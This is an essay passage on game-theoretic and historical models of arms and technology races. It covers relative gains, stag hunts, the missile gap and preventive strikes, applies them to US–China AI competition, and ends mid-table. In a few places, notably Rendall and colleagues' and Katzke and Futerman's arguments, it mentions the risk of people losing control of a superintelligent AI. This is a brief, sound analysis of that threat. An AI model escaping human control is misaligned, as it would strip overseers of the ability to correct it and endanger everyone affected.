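Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face instead of treating it as a fixed taste. Extra wealth makes a rival dangerous if the rival can use it to attack, but much less so if war would be too damaging for either side to consider. The blog essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that scholars should therefore explain how much a state cares about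 relative gains, not assume it.

A calculation much simpler than Powell's model shows how the risk of war can produce *k*. Suppose two states may one day fight over something worth 200, and each unit of the gap between them raises the leader's chance of winning by one percentage point. If the chance of war is 50 percent, each unit of the gap is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 200 = 1, so *g* is 1 and *k* is 0.5. If the chance of war falls to 10 percent, *k* falls to about 0.17. In the earlier example, the states would race only if they put the chance of war above about 44 percent. This fits the fact that French governments worried a great deal about German industrial growth in 1910 and hardly do today.

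Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter less when there are more states. A state that refuses a deal so that one partner won't get ahead falls behind all the others that keep making deals. In the race example, suppose there are five states and each compares itself with the average of the other four. Taking 10 from one of them lowers that average by only 2.5, so *k* has to exceed 0.62, rather than 0.47, for racing to be rational. The effect is limited, because a disaster that hits all five leaves their relative positions unchanged.

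Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated these results in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. Powell defended trying different assumptions about what states want and what constrains them.

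Snidal's result gives little reason for optimism about AI, because the United States and China have most of the compute between them and so each mostly compares itself with the other. Powell's argument is more useful because it makes *k* depend on something governments can influence. Anything that makes a war over Taiwan less likely should also make each side less anxious about the other's progress in AI.

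### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

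A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Unlike *k*, *e* measures only how much a team dislikes losing, not whether it enjoys a rival's misfortune.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning when a rival would otherwise have won is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance when:

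s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, every team takes full precautions. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams increases. It rises with *μ*, because differences in skill then outweigh the advantage of skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. With *μ* set at 2, their formulas produce these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
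|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because teams that know they are close together have the most to gain from neglecting safety. If two teams with an enmity of 1 learn that only 0.1 separates them, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.1 and causes a disaster 90 percent of the time. If the leader learns that it is ahead by 1 or more, it can take full precautions and still win. Teams with no information can't react to a close race, and in this example they take full precautions.

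In the model, a race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Letting every team know all teams' capabilities is sometimes safer than letting each know only its own, but only when enmity is low and skill matters little. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust and, in some situations, increasing secrecy, although they admit that secrecy can damage trust.

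In the model, racers consider a disaster worse than a rival's victory by at most the value of winning, and at an enmity of 1 they consider the two equally bad. A government that fears human extinction might consider a disaster worse than the model allows. The teams also choose only once and cannot respond to what the others do. Two models from 2026 change these assumptions and leave more room for restraint.

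### Two models with more room for restraint

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states trying to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Each state either races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work safe. Each state values a safe win at 1 and a catastrophe at −*C*, where *C* can be as large as the state fears. When the winner takes everything, losing without a catastrophe is worth 0.

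The outcome depends mainly on *C*. In the model, if the states are level, the winner takes everything and both are fairly sure how superintelligence can be built, racing against a state that pauses raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The racer's expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), compared with 0.5 from pausing, so racing is better if *C* is below about 1.6.

If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to match the other, so both might pause or both might race. Doubling the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

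When one state has a clear lead, it may pause while its rival races. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states followed the same policy, and *C* is 2. The leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning anyway, while the laggard races because it would probably lose otherwise. This lowers the leader's chance of winning to 62 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion", and it suggests that a leader's voluntary pause might not persuade its rival to follow.

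The paper's algebra is sound, but its model makes a pause unusually attractive because a state that pauses can still win, and faces no risk if it does. The paper's evidence that governments increasingly fear catastrophe is weaker than the model. It consists largely of open letters, opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024, none of which measures how a president would weigh catastrophe against defeat. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

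In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that respond to each other over time, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the fastest possible AI development. While both firms stay at or below the level that safety research can handle, there is no danger. If either goes beyond it, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits forever.

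In the simplest version, the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. If *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, two risk levels matter:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a slower pace from a level start.
- Above (1 − g)α, a strategy of always racing is no longer an equilibrium, and one based on keeping pace with safety is.

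Between the two levels of risk, both racing and restraint can last. Suppose safety research moves at half of top speed, and at top speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20 percent a year while its rival's lowers them by 10 percent. The two levels are then 5 and 10 percent a year. At 7.5 percent, the firms can keep each other to a safe pace by threatening to race forever if either exceeds it.

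The lower limit depends on α − β, so it falls as the harm from a rival's progress approaches the benefit from one's own. When the two are nearly equal, the firms gain almost nothing if both race, and mutual restraint is possible even when the risk is very low. A stronger conflict of interest only makes racing more likely in the one-off game at the start of this section, but in a repeated contest it can also give both sides a reason to avoid a race that neither would win.

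The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a new model. With a 7.5 percent risk and a discount rate of 30 percent a year, firms can sustain a slower pace if progress stays hidden for no more than about two years and eight months. If it stays hidden longer, a firm can secretly build a lead so large that the punishment comes too late. They suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could make restraint easier.

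This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increases danger. The difference comes mostly from timing. In a single race, a team that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut corners. In a long contest, a team that sees its rival speeding up can respond, and the rival knows it. Governments watch each other for years, so the argument for openness seems stronger to me, except near the end of a race, when a side that is about to win permanently has little reason to fear the other's response.

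### Is AI competition close to zero-sum?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding a race. Either country could lose the race, and the race could lead to war, but Rendall et al. are most concerned that people might lose control of a superintelligent AI. No state gains when its rival loses control of such a system. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and cite the looser American rules on selling H200 chips as evidence that Washington has not consistently acted as though it were in a race.

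*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the main assumption behind racing is also a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would overpower any army, including one with nuclear weapons. If so, losing control of it would be as dangerous as losing a war to it. It could also give a few officials or executives enough power to end democracy in the country that won the race.

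Katzke and Futerman describe the contest as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing makes sense only for a state that expects its rival to race, so the states need a way to reassure each other.

This conclusion also depends on *k*. If each state subtracts *k* times its rival's result from its own, mutual cooperation is worth 10 − 10*k* and racing alone is still worth 2. Once *k* exceeds 0.8, a state does better by racing even against a rival that cooperates, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The 0.8 threshold is specific to Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers. Still, a shared danger alone does not guarantee that both states want to cooperate.

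The best reply to these objections is that states can race even when the contest is not zero-sum, as long as losing looks nearly as bad as the shared disaster and holding back does not remove the danger. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. Rendall and colleagues quote the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" as an example of this thinking.

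The benefits of AI do not weaken the reply either. Suppose racing also produces something worth *b* to each side, such as a new medicine. This adds (1 − *k*)*b* to the value of racing. With *b* at 5 in the original example, racing is worthwhile once *k* exceeds 0.36, instead of 0.47. Shared benefits make AI competition less like a zero-sum game, but they also give states another reason to race.

Still, the reply depends on a government's beliefs about its alternatives. If American restraint and an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 to 5 percent, the same government would hold back. A government that thought extinction three times as bad as Chinese domination would also hold back if it expected China to keep control of any superintelligence it built. I think Rendall and colleagues are right that the danger is shared and that this should matter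 more as the danger grows. Their argument gives less reason for restraint to a government that thinks the danger is small, or that thinks Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction.

The Cold War suggests that even bitter rivals can have a *k* well below 1. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government playing a purely zero-sum game would have seen no benefit in making both sides safer. The two countries still kept building warheads, because their shared interest in preventing accidents did not settle which of them would be stronger.

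## How mistrust and false beliefs start races

Some states race because each hopes to gain at the other's expense. But two governments that would both prefer not to race can still end up racing if neither can be sure what the other wants or how far its technology has advanced.

### The security dilemma and the stag hunt

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. A navy strong enough to keep a country's shipping lanes open, for example, can also blockade its neighbours. They may build warships in response, which the first country then sees as a threat. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the dilemma to explain why states that are content with what they have can still arm against each other.

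Jervis compares their position to a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a rabbit alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag. But a hunter who expects someone else to leave should go after a rabbit too, because otherwise he will get nothing. For two states that could race for a technology, the payoffs might look like this, with each state's own result first and its rival's second:

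| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| State races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, each state does best by matching its rival, so reassurance can prevent a race. Reassurance is useless in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because racing alone is worth more than joint restraint and a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

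How much reassurance a state needs depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that its rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds. More generally, let *u* be what a state gains by holding back instead of racing when its rival holds back (1 in the table), and *v* what it loses by holding back instead of racing when its rival races (2 in the table). Restraint is the better choice when:

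p > v/(u + v)

If holding back alone led to a result of −4 instead of 0, the state would need to be 86 percent sure that its rival would hold back too. Jervis argues that states that are hard to conquer can therefore afford to wait and see. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, and supporters thought that would be a catastrophe. In Katzke and Futerman's example of an AI race, a state that holds back alone does only slightly worse than if it had raced too, so it needs to be only 11 percent sure that its rival will hold back.

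Small doubts on each side can together be enough to start a race. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival wants restraint and a 20 percent chance that it will race regardless. With the payoffs in the table, that is enough trust for the government to hold back. But a peaceful rival has doubts too, and might race out of fear. If the government thinks a peaceful rival would hold back only 80 percent of the time, the overall chance of restraint falls to 64 percent, and the government should race.

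Leaders make this worse when they assume that other states know they mean no harm, because any objection then looks like a sign of guilt. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that a country claiming the new NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Leaders can also fail to consider restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would, and concluded that Britain should build.

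Mistaking an aggressive state for an insecure one can be worse than the reverse. In the 1930s many British leaders thought Hitler had limited grievances that fair treatment would satisfy. Jervis points out that their policy would have suited an insecure Germany, but Germany was aggressive and the policy helped it.

### The fear of a German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by Leó Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Many of the scientists who later joined the American project believed that Germany was ahead.

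Germany was in fact barely competing to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 its officials decided against an industrial effort, and its scientists continued with small reactor experiments, none of which sustained a chain reaction. Allied investigators learned most of this from papers they captured in Strasbourg in November 1944. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*).

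The false belief was about Germany's progress, not its intentions. The United States and Germany were soon at war, so any reassurance from Berlin would have been worthless. The fear also explains the start of the American project better than its completion. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb, he left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. When Germany surrendered, two months before the first test, the United States had nearly finished the weapon and was still at war with Japan.

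### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, many Americans expected the Soviets to have hundreds of missiles before the United States did. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In early 1960, the official American forecast put 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, an intelligence estimate published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still more than the four the Soviets actually had.

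According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, the gap was always a forecast, comparing the force the United States planned to have with the one analysts expected the Soviet Union to build. A 1968 CIA talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, puts most of the blame on the impression that Soviet missile tests and space flights made on officials and the public, though the agency had an obvious interest in playing down its own part. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and came closer to the truth. American spy satellites began to reduce the uncertainty in August 1960, but Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, dates the definitive proof that there was no gap to late 1961. By then John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap and won the presidency.

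The United States sped up its missile programme in response. By 1961 it already had 40 intercontinental missiles, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. It kept building after the error was discovered, and by 1967 it had 1,054. The mistaken fear of Soviet missiles thus helped to cause a real Soviet build-up, which by about 1970 had closed the gap that the American programme had opened.

This case supports the misperception account more than the other two do, but Khrushchev had planted part of the false belief in the hope of winning concessions, and the two governments disagreed bitterly over Berlin and much else. Better information would probably have made the American build-up slower and smaller, but it would not have ended the rivalry.

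### The Anglo-German naval race

Under its naval laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany set out to build a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's. According to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015), Alfred von Tirpitz designed the fleet to deter Britain in war and to pressure it in peacetime into accepting Germany as an equal world empire. Tirpitz had already complained in an 1896 letter, *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, that German policy overlooked the political significance of naval power.

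German planners also believed that Britain couldn't keep up. *The "Risk Fleet"*, a draft memorandum from the Imperial Naval Office in February 1900, argued that Britain would have to spend so much effort replacing old ships that Germany's fleet could grow faster, and that Britain would struggle to find enough sailors. But Britain entered the war in 1914 with 45 modern battleships and battlecruisers built or under construction, against Germany's 26. Germany had reached 58 percent of the British total rather than 67 percent, and its buildup had made an enemy of Britain.

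British leaders made their own mistake in 1909, when they overestimated how quickly Germany could build the new ships. They had expected Germany to have 13 by the spring of 1912. Reports of secret early orders then persuaded the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, that Germany might have 17 or even 21, while Britain would have 18. Newspapers and politicians took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government, which had ordered only two such ships the year before, agreed to a large building programme. *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, by Seligmann, shows that the reports were partly true. Tirpitz admitted that he had promised contracts for two ships months ahead of schedule, by his account to get a better price. But neither ship was finished early. German yards still took 36 to 40 months to build a large warship, partly because the armour plate arrived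 late. The Admiralty knew how good the German factories were but did not know how often they waited for parts. In April 1912 Germany had nine of the new ships in service.

The scare made Britain build faster than it needed to, but correcting the numbers would not have ended the race, because the British were right that Germany was building its fleet against them. Talks on limiting the two navies failed repeatedly. Britain wanted to keep a clear lead at lower cost and Tirpitz wanted to reduce that lead, so no ratio between the fleets could satisfy both.

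The security dilemma made the real conflict between Britain and Germany worse. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, but that no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was only half right, because he ignored the German colonies and trade that the British navy could seize in any quarrel. In 1908 and 1909, many Germans feared that Britain was about to attack their fleet.

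Historians still disagree about how much the race mattered. Bönker reports that many historians of the Royal Navy now play it down, and notes that until well after 1906 Britain planned its fleet mainly with France and Russia in mind. On the German side, according to Defence in Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?* (2016), historians agree that Germany challenged Britain at sea but disagree about why.

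### When it helps to know a rival's progress

If a false estimate can start a race, openness looks like the cure. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it sometimes is. They model two states that are trying to build a powerful and dangerous technology. The set-up is the same as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where less safety means more speed but a greater chance of disaster, except that luck also affects who wins. If a state's lead is its capability minus its safety, compared with the same figure for its rival, then:

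chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If a state that is level with its rival cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 52 percent when *m* is 1, and to 73 percent when *m* is 10.

If both states know that they are exactly level, their best choice is a safety level of 2 divided by the product of *m* and their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, they take full precautions when *m* is 2. When *m* is 10, their safety level falls to 0.22 and the race ends in disaster 78 percent of the time.

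Openness is therefore dangerous when states turn out to be close in capability, as Armstrong and colleagues also found. It helps when they are far apart, because the laggard then has little to gain from cutting corners on safety. If each state knows only its own capability, a weak one may cut corners without knowing whether doing so could help it win. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, openness is safer than this kind of secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

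The danger also grows when the loser can cause a disaster, such as by testing a pathogen or an AI system that it never finishes. Each state then relies partly on its rival's precautions and takes fewer of its own. If both states contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 1, and neither state knows its own capabilities or its rival's, the level of safety they choose can fall by half.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases, but these cases do not test it. They cite the missile gap as a race caused by secrecy when one state was far ahead, and the space race after Sputnik as one caused by openness when the states were closely matched. Some of the cases fit poorly. They use South Africa's secret bomb programme as an example of a race between closely matched rivals, although the established nuclear powers were decades ahead.

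### What the United States and China say and do

American officials talk openly about a race. An executive order of January 2025 set out to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the plan that followed in July was titled *Winning the Race*. Abiri collects many such statements, including Senator Ted Cruz's remark that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation". In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research, and compared it in urgency to the Manhattan Project.

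China's leaders talk more about self-reliance than about winning. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology, that China had to master advanced chips and basic software, and that it should prepare for unprecedented risks. China's ambassador to the United Nations had earlier accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing technological hegemony. In August 2025 the Chinese government published a plan to use AI across the economy, which targets over 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Abiri warns that Beijing debates policy behind closed doors, so outsiders have to infer its aims from speeches and published rules.

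Neither Beijing nor Washington has behaved as though it were in an all-out race to superintelligence. Beijing turned away American chips that Washington was willing to sell. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within two years would probably have bought every chip it could. Rendall and colleagues argue that Washington's decision to sell China the H200 chip also suggests it was not in such a race.

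Chinese companies' ambitions sometimes go beyond the government's plans. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal. An outsider would also struggle to tell whether a data centre full of chips was meant to run software for factories or to train a much more powerful model, since it can do either. This is an example of the security dilemma. As the essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out, one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

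Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests that published comparisons of American and Chinese AI systems could either ease this rivalry or intensify it. Most of these comparisons put China only months behind, so each side knows that the other is close. That knowledge is dangerous if a small lead in self-improving AI would decide the outcome, and much less dangerous if luck and later effort still matter a lot, but nobody knows which is true. The strongest unreleased systems also remain secret, so each government can still imagine a larger gap than the comparisons show.

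### Who gains from the language of a race

In its 2025 submission to the American government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that AI laws passed by individual American states could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to using AI and warned that a shortage of energy could push developers abroad. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a similar argument, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

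In Abiri's view, politicians gain a simple story and companies gain freedom from oversight. Chinese chipmakers benefit too, since the drive for self-reliance brings them orders. These benefits don't prove the warnings false. British shipbuilders profited from the naval scare of 1909, and Germany really was building a fleet against Britain. But a government should look for evidence from people who don't stand to gain from the answer. The Admiralty did this in 1906, when the manager of an arms firm told it that the German manufacturer Krupp was expanding its gun works. One officer noted that confirmation from "an unprejudiced source" was desirable.

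### Does dropping safeguards make a country safer?

Abiri argues that a country that drops its AI safeguards to stay ahead makes itself less secure, even if it keeps its lead. In the near term, it leaves its people more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda. Later, powerful models could help small groups make biological weapons, something only a few state laboratories could once do. In the long run, developers under pressure to be first could release systems that nobody can control. If the rival reasons the same way, both countries end up with more dangerous technology.

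The usual reply is that nobody can count on a rival's restraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries who do not share American values. The stag hunt partly supports this reply, since a state that holds back alone gets the worst result.

This argument is much stronger against a pause than against safeguards in general. Some safeguards protect a country whatever its rival does, so they don't require trust. For example, checking orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder for terrorists in America to build a pathogen, even if China doesn't check orders. A government should adopt such safeguards if their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. But the value of a long pause, or of a rule that slowed the leading developers by many months, depends on what the rival does in the meantime.

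The harm regulation does to competitiveness is less certain than either side suggests. Abiri contends that good regulation often speeds innovation, but much of the research on this concerns environmental rules, and one review Abiri cites found that those rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. China has also kept some of its own rules. In 2023 it removed a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, but kept security assessments and required companies to register their algorithms. However, many of the remaining rules protect the Communist Party from criticism and do little to stop an AI system from escaping control.

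The more governments fear a catastrophe, the less they need to trust each other to pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched states face a stag hunt over a wide range of such fears. If each thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good, the model's numbers imply that it must be about 80 percent sure that its rival will pause before it pauses itself. The threshold falls to about 50 percent if each thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad, and to about 14 percent at six times.

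Each side would still need a way to see whether the other had stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing AI firms. When the risk of disaster is high, each firm in the model would gladly stop if its rivals did, but if it cannot observe them well, it keeps going in the hope that they will stop first.

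## Attack and sabotage to stop a rival from acquiring a technology

A leading state can attack its rival's programme if it finds that denial lets too much of the technology through and racing is too expensive. This seems strange at first, because war harms both sides and some bargain should therefore leave each better off than fighting. If everyone expects the leader to win, the rival could concede most of what is in dispute and both would avoid the war.

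Such bargains can fail because a state that will grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength, which is known as a commitment problem. The weaker state may sincerely offer generous terms today, but once it has the new weapon it can demand better ones, and no court will hold it to the old deal. The leader therefore has to compare a war now with a peace whose terms will get worse for it.

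### When an attack pays

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, work out when the leader should choose war. In their model, two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 in every period. A has the technology and B does not. Either can start a war, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. The model uses these quantities:

- λ is the chance that B acquires the technology in any one period.
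- p10 is A's chance of winning a war while it alone has the technology.
- p11 is A's chance of winning once both have it.
- cA and cB are what a war costs A and B, in that period and in every later one.
- δ is the value of a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now.

A attacks when:

p10 − cA + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(p10 − p11) > 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(cA + cB)

The 1 on the right is the best offer B can make, which is to let A have the whole prize until B gets the technology.

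Suppose p10 is 0.9, p11 is 0.5, each side's cost is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. War gives A an average of 0.8 per period, its 0.9 chance of the prize minus the cost. Accepting B's best offer gives A 1 per period until B gets the technology, but only 0.6 after that. A therefore attacks if λ exceeds about 0.053, which means that it expects B to get the technology in under 19 periods on average.

In this example, denial can remove A's motive for war. If λ is 0.10, peace is worth about 14.8 to A in total and war is worth 16, so A attacks. If export controls cut λ to 0.04, B's expected wait grows from 10 periods to 25, peace is worth about 16.5, and A does not attack. The prospect of a more destructive war can also deter A. If the cost to each side were 0.2 instead of 0.1, A would not attack even if B were certain to succeed next period.

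Bas and Coe's plainest example is the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. Northern Maori tribes got muskets from European traders first and attacked tribes that had none. By some estimates, the fighting reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes attacked because traders would soon supply the other tribes too. That is plausible, but a tribe with muskets and an old grudge could also have attacked just to win land and captives, without considering whether its rivals would later get muskets.

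### Why A waits and B hides

B's chance of success in a given year, λ, usually rises as its programme advances. Bas and Coe show that A may then put off an attack. If λ is only 1 percent this year, A can postpone a war until next year with little risk. As λ rises, waiting becomes more dangerous, and A may eventually strike.

During the delay, B may get lucky and succeed while A still thinks success is years away, and A can then no longer prevent it.

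B can improve its odds by hiding its progress. If A could watch every step, it could wait until B was about to succeed and attack then. If A sees nothing, B's success could come in any of many years, and the danger doesn't look urgent in any one of them. Simply claiming to be far from success doesn't help B, because a state close to success would make the same claim. Inspectors can make the claim believable, so a state whose work is going slowly may gain from letting them in.

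In Bas and Coe's model, A knows that B has a programme and is unsure only how far it has got. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, consider doubt about whether a programme exists. If A can see B's decision to start one, the threat of attack deters B and there is peace. If A cannot see it, B may be tempted to build the weapon secretly and reveal it once it is finished. A knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that B has a programme.

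Suppose A would lose 20 by attacking B and 100 if B surprised it with a new weapon. A should attack once it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that B is building the weapon. At that threshold, four out of five attacks would hit states that were not building it. If a better air force cut A's loss from attacking to 5, A would attack at a 5 percent chance, and 19 out of 20 attacks at that threshold would be mistaken. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it suspected that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and afterwards found that it had not.

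### Two attacks the United States did not make

In June 1946 President Truman wrote a note to himself about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin, but he never tried to stop the Soviet programme by force. The United States had sent most of its army home, had few bombs, and did not know where many of the Soviet plants were. Historians usually explain his restraint by the losses a war would have brought or by moral objections to starting one.

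Bas and Coe suggest that American officials also thought they could decide later whether to attack, because intelligence estimates gave 1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. American rearmament after the first Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War took only two years, so the United States could have prepared for war earlier if the matter had seemed urgent. In their account, the Soviet Union was lucky and had help from its spies. Bas and Coe concede that they cannot tell from their model whether the low estimates were needed to explain American restraint or whether the costs alone were enough.

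The likely consequences of attacking the Soviet Union probably explain American restraint better than surprise at the date of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. The Soviet arsenal remained small for several years after the test, and some Americans called for a preventive strike during the 1950s, but no president ordered one, even after the initial surprise had passed.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how seriously President Kennedy considered stopping China's nuclear programme. The options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and using small nuclear weapons against Chinese nuclear plants. In 1963 an American envoy sounded out Khrushchev, who was not interested. The United States decided that the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its bomb in October 1964.

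A State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance between the major powers. In the model's terms, the difference between p10 and p11 was small, so even a high λ did not justify a war. China's arsenal did stay small for decades. In 1969, when China already had the bomb, the Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites but also held back.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

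*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack when they believed that a rival might use the bomb or behave aggressively once it had one. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers less than earlier scholars had thought.

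States are much more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian government's nuclear programme than a democracy's, and they rarely attack without a history of violent conflict with the target. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime raids since 1941. Israel carried out both, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and had already fought both countries in several wars. Most other attacks took place during wars already under way.

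Governments have considered and dropped many attacks. India planned to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi approved a raid before calling it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant in the 1970s. In 1994 American officials were ready to risk a war over North Korea's reactor but negotiated a deal instead. The drawbacks of attacking weighed heavily in several of these decisions, which doesn't fit well with the statistical finding. These drawbacks may affect whether a planned attack goes ahead more than whether a government starts planning one.

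*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) studied the results of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime raids delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The table lists some of the less famous cases.

| Attack | Effect on the programme | What happened afterwards |
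|---|---|---|
| Allied attacks on a heavy water plant in Norway, 1942–44 | A bombing raid in November 1943 cost a few months' production | Germany tried to move the heavy water home, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it |
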